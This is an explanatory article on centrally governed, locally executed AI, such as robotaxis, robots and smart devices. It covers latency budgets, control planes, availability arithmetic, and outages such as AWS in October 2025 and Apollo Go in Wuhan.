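# Centrally governed, locally run AI: latency, connectivity, sovereignty and oversight

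## What central governance and local execution mean

An AI system can run in a distant data centre or on the machine that acts on its output. A car, delivery robot, phone or hospital server can run its own model without sending any data elsewhere. Engineers call these devices and local sites the edge because they sit at the outer end of a network. *Edge AI and Regulatory Readiness* (Khanvilkar, 2025) defines edge AI as AI computation on local devices or on-premises gateways instead of centralised cloud servers. Local execution means running the model on the device and choosing the device's actions there, without waiting for a remote server.

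Under central governance with local execution, the model runs on the device and the device chooses its own actions, but the centre decides which actions it may choose from. The centre is the body that sets the rules, together with its servers and staff, and it may be an operator, a vendor or a state. A policy is a rule from the centre that states what a device may, must or must not do, written so that software can check it. A company with a thousand vehicles, for example, will usually want one set of policies for all of them.

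Organisations that adopt this arrangement have four aims. The first is speed. Khanvilkar gives autonomous vehicles and industrial controls as cases where a decision cannot wait for a long round trip over the network. The second is to keep working offline, and Computer Weekly reports that local processing helps companies react when they lose central connectivity. The third is local control. At its simplest, this means that data stays on site, so that a clinic can analyse its medical images without exporting them, but it extends to the larger and more disputed idea of sovereignty. The fourth is oversight, which requires somebody to know what the devices are doing and be able to correct them. Computer Weekly expects highly regulated industries in particular to demand evidence trails. Businesses often hope to save money as well, but the same article counts short-term savings among the most overestimated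 motives, since new hardware and its upkeep are expensive at the start.

### Four questions to ask of any deployment

Calling a system "in the cloud" or "on the device" describes only where the model runs. Where the rules come from, which machine enforces them by allowing or blocking actions, and who can change them later can all vary independently. For example, *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded AI Agent Systems at the Edge* (2026) describes two versions of the same kind of agent. One runs a small language model on the device, and the other forwards sensor inputs to a larger model in the cloud. A single governance layer provides logging, debugging support and policy enforcement for both, so moving the model doesn't require moving the governance.

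Four combinations of answers are common enough to deserve names.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who makes the rules | Where enforcement happens | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the cloud | Data centre | Centre | Data centre | Centre, at once |
| Cloud with a local fallback | Data centre; device when offline | Centre | Data centre; device when offline | Centre, but an offline device keeps its old rules until it reconnects |
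| Local execution under central rules | Device | Centre | Device | Centre, once the change reaches the device |
| Local execution with no centre | Device | Whoever runs the device | Device, if anywhere | Whoever runs the device |

Some of Amazon's Echo speakers moved into the first row in 2025. They had offered a setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", that let the speaker process commands itself. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Amazon would withdraw the setting on 28 March and then process all recordings in its data centres. Amazon told customers it was doing this because new generative features need the processing power of its cloud, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. If owners did nothing, Amazon would switch their speakers to a different setting, under which it deletes recordings after processing them. Local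 processing on these speakers had therefore depended on Amazon's permission.

Google's Firebase, a toolkit for app developers, offers the second arrangement with one line of code. Firebase's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps* lists four modes, including one that uses only the cloud and one that uses only the device. In PREFER_IN_CLOUD mode, the app sends requests to a cloud-hosted model when the phone is online and to a model on the phone when it is offline. Any other failure produces an error. The fallback is a different model, from Google's smaller Gemini Nano line, and developers configure the two separately, so a limit set on the cloud model applies on the phone only if the developer sets it there too. Each response carries a label showing which of the two models produced it.

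### Local execution under central rules: Waymo

The third arrangement raises most of the difficulties, and the robotaxi company Waymo is a well-documented example. Waymo calls the onboard computer the "brain" of its driving system. A vehicle in a confusing situation can ask a remote employee for context, but according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the onboard system stays in control throughout and keeps acting on what it knows while it waits. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the system can use or reject the advice. About 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and they did not monitor vehicles continuously. These are the company's own descriptions, but it would be hard for so few people to drive that many cars remotely.

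Waymo nevertheless sets the limits within which every vehicle drives, and it can change them quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes an example. On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied vehicle came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed. The same day Waymo tightened the limits for all 3,791 affected vehicles, to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its safety board decided on a formal recall four days later.

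Waymo made the change through the vehicles' maps and weather-related operational controls. It had not finished the permanent remedy when it filed, so it relied on a new rule about where to drive until the vehicles could respond better to water. It did the same in June, because its software could let vehicles enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes a recall covering 3,871 units, in which Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software.

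Waymo owns all the affected vehicles, which made the April change simpler. According to the filing, the company therefore had no owners or dealers to notify. A manufacturer that had sold its cars to the public would have the same technical means to change the rules, but it would be less clear who was allowed to.

### Local execution with no centre

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that term for models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) users can download and run on their own computers. The smaller model needs a consumer device with 16 GB of memory, according to *LLMs4All* (2025).

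A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can update safety filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that none of these interventions is available once the weights are public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release, attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI could neither add safeguards nor withdraw access. OpenAI released the models with a licence and a usage policy but kept no technical means of enforcing them on other people's computers.

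A hospital group could download gpt-oss-20b, install it at thirty sites and impose its own rules on all of them, which would make the group the centre. "No centre" describes a particular deployment, and the same weights can appear in any row of the table.

### Control plane and data plane

The standard engineering terms for the part of a system that sets rules and the part that acts on them come from computer networking. A network switch receives packets of data and forwards, drops or alters each one. Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015), in *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, call the parts that handle the packets the forwarding plane or data plane. The control plane decides how devices should forward packets and sends them those decisions. The data plane then looks up each packet's route in a table that the control plane has already filled in, rather than working out a new route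 each time.

These definitions do not require a control plane to be central. Haleplidis and colleagues note that each router traditionally ran its own, so the control plane as a whole was spread over the network. The management plane, which monitors, configures and maintains devices, was centralized. A control plane sends updates within milliseconds, whereas a management plane reacts over minutes, hours or days. Software-defined networking, the approach their document describes, moved control into a logically central controller and blurred the difference between the two planes. It also made switches dependent on that controller. In the basic design, if a switch cannot reach its controller, the affected traffic has no service until the connection returns.

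In writing about AI, "control plane" usually covers both control and management. By the older measure, Waymo's flood rule, which took effect within a day, looks more like management than control. In *The Internet of Collaborating Things*, Hanafy, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2026) have the control plane decide "which device runs what, under whose authority", and they include monitoring in it. In their running example, a delivery robot arrives at a building it does not belong to. The building's control plane checks the robot's credentials, works out what it may use during this visit (the indoor map and one smart lock, for example) and issues short-lived tokens for those resources. Message-handling software on the devices then checks a token at each interaction, which takes very little time because the control plane has already decided what the robot may use. This is a position paper, and nobody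 has yet shown the scheme working at scale. The robot in the example can be governed by its owner's centre and the building's at the same time, a complication that an example with a single fleet would not show.

Designers of AI agents for office work have adopted the same split, partly because they do not want to rely on the agent to enforce its own limits. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes a shared control plane for company rules instead of separate logic in each application. *KedgeFlow* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted. The agent may propose an action, but a control plane approves or refuses it, and a separate enforcement plane checks the exact request before the action runs.

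### Central command and decentralised execution

The US Air Force has long worked on the human version of this problem, which is how to get aircraft that are far from headquarters, and sometimes out of contact, to serve one plan. Its *Volume 1 Basic Doctrine* (2015) lists "Centralized Control and Decentralized Execution" first among its tenets of airpower. In *Distributed Control* (2023), Coleman, an Air Force colonel, wrote that the service had built its doctrine around this tenet for over 45 years.

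Since 2021, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1, The Air Force* has named mission command as the governing philosophy, meaning that subordinates are free to decide how to accomplish what their commander intends. It also divides the old pair into centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. Coleman considers this a radical change, whereas Mulgund, in *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, presents it as an evolution of the earlier tenet. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* gives the motive for the change, which is the need for airmen who can carry out missions when isolated from higher-level decision makers. It also admits, in a passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that recent decades had "typified centralization at all levels".

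The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) gives the fullest definitions. Centralised command gives one commander the responsibility and authority to plan, direct and coordinate the force. Distributed control delegates specified authorities to subordinate commanders so that they can plan and run their assigned operations. Decentralised execution delegates less. Subordinates adapt their tasks to the situation, but they act on the superior's authority, and the superior can change the purpose of the mission. Commanders state their intent, along with restraints (what subordinates cannot do) and constraints (what they must do). Some delegated authorities last only for a limited time. The publication warns that too little authority may push subordinates to exceed their limits, and that too much may produce chaotic, uncoordinated operations.

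A fleet of devices fits this fairly well, since the centre commands and the vehicles execute. Distributed control has a counterpart only where a middle body, such as a regional depot, can issue its own rules while headquarters is out of reach. Restraints correspond closely to what a policy says devices "must not" do, and constraints to what it says they "must" do.

The comparison does not hold for intent. The 2025 publication says that decentralised execution does not mean agreements of the form "if this, then you can do that", because modern war requires more latitude. A policy that software can check consists largely of such agreements. A capable model may well infer from written instructions what its operator wants, but the software still checks its actions against if-then rules.

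Doctrine also doesn't reliably show what organisations do in practice. The same 2025 publication states that centralised control through the theatre's air operations centre remains the preferred method and that distributed control is used conditionally. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-70, Strategic Attack*, which keeps the older wording, allows more direct influence over tactical execution when an operation needs very precise timing. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (July 2026) still judged the principles "under-realized in practice". Organisations seem to find it hard not to use a working link to their subordinates.

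### A fleet of 1,000 delivery vehicles

A hypothetical fleet illustrates these ideas with numbers. It has 1,000 delivery vehicles, each travelling at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) and running its own model on board, under rules set by one centre. A vehicle needs permission for certain actions, such as entering a pedestrian street or pulling into a loading bay, but not to steer or brake. Each vehicle takes one of these restricted actions every 10 seconds, which is 360 an hour per vehicle, one for every 100 metres of road, and 100 a second across the fleet. Real vehicles park, queue and bunch together, but the example assumes a steady rate to keep the arithmetic simple.

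Two pieces of software handle each permission. The decision point checks whether the policy allows the action, and the enforcement point lets the action through or blocks it. Escalation means passing a case the vehicle can't handle to a larger remote model or to a person, as in Waymo's remote assistance.

A partition is a period in which a vehicle and the centre cannot exchange messages. If the centre changes a rule during a partition, the vehicle's copy is out of date, and staleness measures how far it lags behind the current rules. The centre may also want to take back a permission it has given, which is called revocation. One way to prepare for this is to grant the permission as a lease, which expires after a set time unless the centre renews it.

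Designers must also choose what a vehicle does when it loses contact. A fail-open vehicle keeps operating under its old permission, and a fail-closed one stops. Stopping on a busy road can be dangerous, so a vehicle needs a safe stop, a state it enters when it cannot continue, such as pulling over or halting where it is.

The centre learns about all this mostly from telemetry, the records that a vehicle sends about its state and actions. It can also ask for attestation, cryptographic evidence from the vehicle's hardware of which software and policy the vehicle is running.

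## Why a distant model can miss its deadline

A vehicle or robot that relies on a model in a data centre has to wait for each answer, and it may keep moving while it waits. The deadline is the latest moment an answer is still useful. A vehicle braking for a pedestrian may have a fraction of a second, while a farm controller deciding whether to save water ahead of a drought has hours or days.

### The time budget

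Six steps separate an event in front of a camera from the machine's response. The camera records the event (sensing), the device sends the image to the data centre (upload), the request waits for a free processor (queueing), the model computes an answer (inference), the answer travels back (download), and the motors or brakes act on it (actuation). The machine meets its deadline only if

sensing + upload + queueing + inference + download + actuation ≤ deadline

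A model on the device needs no upload or download, and requests to it rarely have to queue, but a small onboard computer usually takes longer to run inference than a data centre does.

Suppose a data centre drove one of the 1,000 delivery vehicles from the earlier example, and the four steps from upload to download took 250 ms. At 10 metres a second, the vehicle would travel 2.5 metres before the answer arrived. Braking at 5 metres per second squared would take another 10 metres, so the wait would lengthen the stopping distance by a quarter. An onboard model that answered in 50 ms would add only half a metre.

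Distance sets a minimum for the network part of the budget. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. Each 100 km between the device and the server adds 200 km to the round trip, and therefore about 1 ms, however good the equipment.

Real connections are slower than the speed of light in fibre would allow. *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (Nguyen et al., 2026) tested a cloud server in Mumbai from Singapore, because Amazon's Singapore region did not offer the processors the team wanted. The two cities are roughly 3,900 km apart, which implies a minimum round trip of 39 ms, but the average was 84 ms. Cables do not run straight, and routers and radio links add delays. Even with almost no distance to cover, the round trip to servers beside the team's own 5G base station took about 20 ms.

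Inference time varies far more than this. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On a Jetson AGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots, the median time per call ranged from 77 ms to 6.3 seconds before optional optimisations. Model size explained little of the difference. The slowest model, VLA-0, writes movements as digits and has to generate 208 tokens (small pieces of text) one after another for each call. GR00T N1.7 is only slightly smaller, but it produces a whole batch of movements in a few passes and was 53 times faster.

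### Why the slowest responses matter

Suppose that 99 responses out of 100 take 100 ms and the last takes 2 seconds. The average is only 119 ms, but a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel 20 metres while waiting for the slow response. Engineers therefore specify a percentile instead of an average. A 99th percentile of 250 ms means that 99% of responses arrive within that time.

Even if only 1% of responses are slow, a system that makes frequent requests will often have to wait. Each vehicle in the example fleet takes a restricted action every 10 seconds. If it asked the centre for permission each time, it would get a slow response about every 17 minutes, and the fleet would get one every second. A remote model that steered a vehicle 20 times a second would be late every 5 seconds. If a task needs ten answers, the chance that at least one is slow is almost 10%. This arithmetic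 treats delays as independent, but a congested network or busy server tends to delay many requests together. A vehicle can probably cope better with scattered late answers than with several in a row.

A model can meet a deadline on average and still miss it often. In tests by Yet and colleagues, a model used replayed video from a walking robot to choose between going forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. One version, running beside the 5G base station, answered in 498 ms on average but missed the 500 ms deadline in 37% of 903 requests. Another version averaged 402 ms and missed the deadline in only 1%.

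### How delay destabilises feedback control

A machine under feedback control measures its error, corrects it and measures again, often many times a second. If the measurements arrive late, the controller corrects an error that has already shrunk or reversed. The machine then overshoots, and with enough delay each overshoot is larger than the last.

Engineers calculate how much delay a control loop can tolerate from two of its properties. Imagine the error as a swing from side to side. The controller corrects slow swings strongly and fast ones weakly, and the crossover frequency is the point at which the correction is exactly as strong as the error. The phase margin is how much later in the swing the correction could come, at that frequency, before it started to reinforce the error. Both use radians, and one full swing is 2π radians, or about 6.28. A delay uses up phase margin in proportion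 to the crossover frequency, so

delay margin (seconds) = phase margin (radians) ÷ crossover frequency (radians per second)

Suppose a vehicle is lining itself up with a loading bay, and its controller sets a speed of 4 centimetres a second for every centimetre of remaining error, so it moves at 40 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres off. This simple loop has a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and a phase margin of π/2, or 1.57 radians, so its delay margin is 1.57 ÷ 4, or 0.39 seconds (390 ms). With a total delay of 250 ms, the vehicle would overshoot the bay and swing back before settling, and with 400 ms the swings would slowly grow.

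A designer can double the delay margin to 0.79 seconds by halving the speed the controller sets for each centimetre of error, but the vehicle then takes about twice as long to correct itself. A slow machine can therefore tolerate a distant controller more easily than a fast one.

The formula assumes a constant delay and a controller that responds in proportion to the error. Neural networks that move robots don't work this way, so researchers have to find their limits by experiment. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a small test in which a Franka robot arm had to put a toy bear into a box. In half of the trials, the target moved up to 10 cm while the arm reached for it.

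With no added delay, a method called VLASH succeeded in 100% of trials with a still target and 90% with a moving one. An extra round-trip delay of 400 ms reduced these rates to 60% and 30%, and 1,000 ms reduced both to zero. The study's own design ran the vision encoder and the part that produces movements on a local workstation, and only the largest part of the model on a second machine. With 1,000 ms of added delay, it still succeeded in 80% of trials with a still target and 70% with a moving one. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but VLASH's fall to zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

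A success rate does not always show the effect of delay. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports a test with a UR10e arm in which two of the four set-ups included about 161 ms of network time. Each set-up succeeded in 12 to 15 of 20 attempts. The arm carried the cup to the basket in every attempt and failed only when letting go, so the success rate could show little about the effect of delay.

### Sending several movements at once

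Many robot models hide part of the delay by returning a series of movements, called an action chunk, from each call. Xu and colleagues used a simulator that carries out one movement every 50 ms. A call that returns 50 movements supplies 2.5 seconds of motion, so the next call can take up to 2.5 seconds without leaving the robot idle. Even with chunking, only 10 of the 19 configurations they tested on the Jetson kept up.

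But the robot makes the last movement in the chunk using an image that is at least 2.5 seconds old. If someone moves the cup in the meantime, the robot still reaches for the old position. Longer chunks make better use of each call but delay feedback, as *vla.cpp* also notes.

A robot can also send new images before the previous answer has come back. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated that a robot using 4G to reach a distant data centre would then receive 50.5 answers a second instead of 3.7, but each answer would still arrive 273 ms after the robot took the picture. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second would by then be 2.7 metres past the place where it took the picture.

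### Cloud and device compared

Measurements favour running the model on the device less clearly than the argument so far suggests. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes running the same navigation model on a four-legged robot and on a remote server. A study by Yet and colleagues compares a device, a server beside a 5G base station and the server in Mumbai. *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026) compares a nearby server with a commercial cloud service. *LocalNav* (Baumann, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an onboard computer can match the response time of a leading cloud model.

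| Source | Task and model | Time on the device | Time over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* | Planning a path; Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 204 ms average (Jetson Thor) | 196 ms average (remote server) |
| Yet and colleagues | Choosing a direction; Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.7–5.4 s average (Jetson Orin NX) | 0.39–0.49 s average (GH200 beside 5G base station); 0.52–0.56 s average (H100 in Mumbai) |
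| Ahmad and colleagues | Answering questions about a camera image; Llama-3.2-11B | Not compared | 1.60 s (L4 at a nearby site); 1.69 s (NVIDIA's cloud service) |
| Baumann and colleagues | Choosing where to search next; Qwen3.5-4B on the device, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the cloud | About 29 s, then about 7 s after optimisation (Jetson Orin AGX) | 9.5 s median |

Baumann and colleagues give device times per search, so the two device figures in their row are those times divided by the average number of queries.

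A data centre answers sooner than a computer on the robot if it saves more time on inference than the network adds. For π0, a widely used robot model, Jiang and colleagues calculated an inference time of 52.6 ms on a Jetson Thor, which runs on the robot, and 3.2 ms on a B100, a data-centre processor. The B100 is therefore faster overall if the network adds less than about 49 ms. A B100 near the robot would answer in 27.8 ms over 5G, but would take 73 ms over 4G, longer than the Thor. By their figures, about 50 ms of the 4G time is the link's basic round-trip delay, and most of the rest is spent uploading images. These calculations assume ideal software. On an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, a well-tuned program reached 73% to 83% of the calculated speed.

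Yet a test on real hardware showed a much larger gap. Despite the distance, the server in Mumbai answered about nine times faster than the robot's own computer. That computer was weak and missed even a one-second deadline every time, while the Mumbai server always met it. Of the three options, only a server beside the base station handled a half-second deadline well. The best version there met it in 99% of requests, compared with at most 33% for the Mumbai server.

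A stronger onboard computer can come close to a remote server's average speed. The Qwen robot's remote server was 8 ms faster on average than its onboard computer, but the server's response times varied more and sometimes spiked. The report therefore considers the onboard computer more suitable for tasks such as tracking, in which the robot follows a moving target.

Moving a model closer makes little difference if the model is slow. Ahmad and colleagues gained only 5% by using a nearby server, because generating text took over 85% of the total time on that server. The nearby and distant sites probably also used different processors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance.

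Baumann and colleagues got an onboard model to answer faster than the cloud. They trained it to write shorter answers and stored its weights with fewer bits, which helped because the device's memory limits how fast it can generate text. But the faster model was less capable, finding its target in 34.5% of simulated searches, against 41.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cloud response times varied widely, with a mean of 10.9 seconds and a standard deviation of 5.7 seconds.

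None of these experiments involved a road vehicle. A walking robot can usually stop and wait for half a second, but a vehicle at 36 km/h travels 5 metres in that time. The results are therefore a better guide to response times than to how much delay is safe for a vehicle.

### An estimate of 100 to 500 ms

Some published figures for cloud delay are not based on measurements. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026), the source of the shared governance layer described earlier, gives the round trip to a cloud agent as 100 to 500 ms without citing a source, and later as 100 to 1,000 ms. The paper states that its evaluation is conceptual and that it does not provide end-to-end performance figures.

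Their range is a reasonable rough guess for a small model on a good connection. The Qwen robot's 196 ms falls inside it, and the answers from Mumbai are just above it. It is far too low for a large model that reasons at length, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the search task. If it covers only the network, most of it is higher than the 84 ms to Mumbai or the 161 ms in the UR10e test. The range is not reliable enough to use as a specification without measuring the actual connection and model. The 250 ms in the vehicle example is a similar assumption.

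Rüb and Gerhards's other estimates also suggest that local execution is not always faster. They expect a small language model on a local computer to need between 200 ms and several seconds, which may well be longer than their estimate for a cloud round trip. The device has a clear advantage only for simple reflexes, such as stopping a motor that vibrates too much, which they estimate would take under 10 ms.

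### Tasks that can wait

Many decisions do not need an answer within a second. In Baumann and colleagues' system, the language model only chooses which room or object the robot goes to next. A separate program on the robot steers around obstacles, which requires 5 to 10 decisions a second. The robot queries the language model about six times per search, so waiting ten seconds for an answer slows the search but is not dangerous.

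Running the model in a data centre can also be cheaper. Rüb and Gerhards describe a field of soil sensors whose simple controllers open and close valves by local rules and fetch longer-term instructions from the cloud. They estimate that each controller costs $2 to $10, while a computer that could run a small language model costs $50 to $200 or more. For a decision needed once an hour, they also expect the cloud version to use much less energy.

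Some deadlines depend on how early the device sends its request. A delivery vehicle that requests permission 100 metres before a pedestrian street can give the centre 10 seconds to reply without slowing down. A remote person takes longer to reply, so the vehicle has to send the request earlier or be able to wait. Planning ahead cannot give the vehicle more time to react when a child runs into the road.

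The table below assumes a working connection. Some of the deadlines come from the experiments above, but those for the reflex, the permission and the irrigation plan are illustrative.

| Task | Approximate deadline | Where a model can answer in time |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a motor that vibrates too much | 10 ms | Device |
| One arm movement at 20 a second, without chunks | 50 ms | Device with a fast model, or a nearby server on a fast link |
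| Setting a mobile robot's speed and direction | 100–200 ms | Device, or a nearby server if its slowest responses are fast enough |
| Choosing a direction from a camera image, with little margin for error | 500 ms | Nearby server or a strong onboard computer |
| The same choice at a more relaxed pace | 1 s | Nearby server, or a data centre several thousand kilometres away |
| Permission to enter a street 100 metres ahead, at 10 metres a second | 10 s | Device or data centre |
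| Choosing which room to search next | About 10 s, longer if the robot can stand still | Device or data centre |
| Planning a field's irrigation | Hours | Data centre |

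## What happens when the link or the cloud fails

The deadlines in the table above assume that the centre eventually responds. When it doesn't, a device has to rely on what it has on board. How much it can do depends partly on what has failed, since a patchy radio link leaves it more options than a dead one.

### Kinds of disconnection

A link is lost when it carries no data, for example because a vehicle has entered a tunnel or a storm has brought down a mast. The outage may last minutes or days, and until the link returns, the device has only the rules and data it already held.

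An intermittent link drops and comes back, perhaps many times an hour. Messages eventually get through, so a device that can hold a request for a few seconds and resend it may lose very little.

A thin link stays up but carries little data. At 64 kilobits a second, a 1-kilobyte request for permission takes an eighth of a second to send, a 100-kilobyte camera image takes 12.5 seconds, and a 5-gigabyte model takes more than a week to download. A device on such a link can follow new central rules but can't make much use of a central model.

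In a cloud failure, the device's link still works and it can reach the rest of the internet, but the central servers return errors or don't respond. Often only some of them fail, so one server may keep reporting normal status while the server that grants permissions is down.

Devices usually detect a loss of contact by a missing heartbeat, a short message that the centre sends at fixed intervals. Designers have to decide how many missed heartbeats count as a loss. Suppose the centre sends one a second and the network drops 2% of them at random. If each vehicle in the example fleet of 1,000 declared a loss after three misses in a row, it would raise a false alarm about every 35 hours, and the fleet would have one about every two minutes. Waiting for six misses would reduce this to about two false alarms a year for the whole fleet, but a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second would travel 60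 metres before registering a real loss. Real networks tend to drop messages in bursts, so false alarms would be more common than calculated here.

A missing heartbeat can mean that either the link or the centre has failed. A device can help distinguish the two by trying a second server that somebody else runs. If that server answers, the fault is probably at the centre, and every other device in the fleet probably has the same problem.

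### Availability arithmetic

Availability is the share of the time that something works. Suppose a device's link works 99.5% of the time and the cloud service behind it 99.9%. The device needs both, so if they fail independently the two figures multiply:

0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.994, or 99.4%

The 0.6% downtime comes to about 52 hours a year, about 44 from the link and 9 from the service. During those hours, a delivery vehicle working day and night would attempt almost 19,000 restricted actions while unable to contact the centre.

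The total does not show how long each failure lasts. It could be nine minutes a day, which a delivery company might hardly notice, or two days during a single storm.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation covers one device at a time. If the vehicles' links fail independently, about five of the 1,000 are out of contact at any moment, and almost never more than 20. When the cloud service fails, all 1,000 lose contact together. Cloud failures cause far fewer lost hours than link failures, but the fleet could block a city during them. If every vehicle stopped when it lost contact, and a crew needed half an hour to move each one, 20 crews could clear five vehicles in half an hour but would need 25 hours to clear 1,000.

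Shared faults also make backups less useful than they look. Suppose each vehicle gets a second mobile connection, also with 99.5% availability. If the two fail independently, both will be down at the same time for only 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each network's failures have a common cause, such as a power cut that affects both, the figure rises to about four and a half hours. A second connection also doesn't help when the cloud service fails.

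### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest seller of cloud computing, disabled household devices whose own internet connections were working. According to Amazon's published summary, the fault began when two copies of the software that automatically maintains internet address records for DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases, interfered with each other. This left the record for the northern Virginia region empty, so other programs, including many of Amazon's own, could no longer find the database.

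Many Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers stopped responding. Some customers of Eight Sleep, which sells a mattress cover that heats and cools the bed, complained that their beds were stuck at the wrong temperature or tilted upright. The beds weren't broken, but their controls depended on AWS. Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and the company soon let customers control the bed from a nearby phone over Bluetooth.

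Engineers restored the address record in under three hours, but some services took most of the day to recover. One reason was that Amazon's software for managing its servers holds leases on them, and many of these leases expired while the database was unreachable. The software then tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out.

A fleet could do the same to its centre. The example fleet normally sends 100 requests a second. If all 1,000 vehicles retried once a second during an outage, the centre would receive ten times its normal load as soon as it came back. Designers therefore usually make devices wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failed attempt.

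### The Apollo Go failure in Wuhan

A stuck car is more dangerous than a stuck mattress because it can cause a crash. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The police hotline began receiving reports at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang's *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026). Videos showed cars standing on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer said the failure had affected at least 100 vehicles, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Carscoops (2026) later put the number at around 200.

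Some passengers spent nearly two hours in the cars. One of them, Lu Guanggu, told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road and that his calls to customer service went unanswered. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. In HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a report from Hong Kong, a Mr Lu, apparently the same man, described lorries speeding past on both sides. The car eventually drove itself off the main carriageway, but only after the in-car SOS system responded, according to Wang.

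FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes another passenger who pressed the SOS button and reached an employee within seconds. The employee blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger got out. Police reported no injuries, although Wang mentions videos of other vehicles running into the back of stopped robotaxis.

Nobody has published an official explanation. The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding, which could cover almost any cause. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, and in early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu still had not.

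The first of two main unofficial accounts is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped at the same time. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, presents the lost connection as fact without giving a source. The messages about the network fit this account, but they are weak evidence because an automated announcement or a customer service script might not be based on a diagnosis.

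In the second account, Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop where they were and collect data. Carscoops attributes this to an unnamed source. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* attributes the same account to Nikkei Asia and Reuters and calls it the investigation's preliminary conclusion, with a final report expected by the end of May. The two articles may well rely on the same original reporting, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

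The two accounts call for different remedies. If the cars lost contact, they needed to be better at driving without it. If engineers ordered them to stop, the link was working and delivered a harmful order, so better offline driving would not have prevented the stop. A simultaneous stop fits either account. So does the later movement of Lu's car, which suggests that at least this car could still drive.

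The scale of the failure led the authorities to act before they had explained it. On 14 April the industry ministry told local governments to inspect their road tests and strengthen oversight, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). By the end of the month China had also suspended new permits for highly automated vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed suspended, while its rivals kept their existing services running.

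The Straits Times reported in July that officials were gradually issuing permits again, after an industry-wide review that ended in late June. By August people could hail Apollo Go cars in some outlying districts of Wuhan, although FintecDaily found that some users in one district waited a long time without getting one. Baidu also revised its terms of service that month, and they now list network failures and interrupted communications among the risks a passenger accepts by ordering a ride.

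### Halting

A vehicle that has lost contact can halt where it is, pull over, continue with reduced functions or continue as normal. Halting is the least demanding option, since it needs little more than working brakes. It is often the right choice for a slow robot in a warehouse, where a stationary machine is unlikely to hurt anyone.

A stationary vehicle is a hazard on a fast road. A driver travelling at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 69 metres to stop. If a lorry in front changed lanes and revealed a halted robotaxi 40 metres ahead, the driver would hit it at about 72 km/h. Passengers who get out to escape this risk have to walk through the same traffic.

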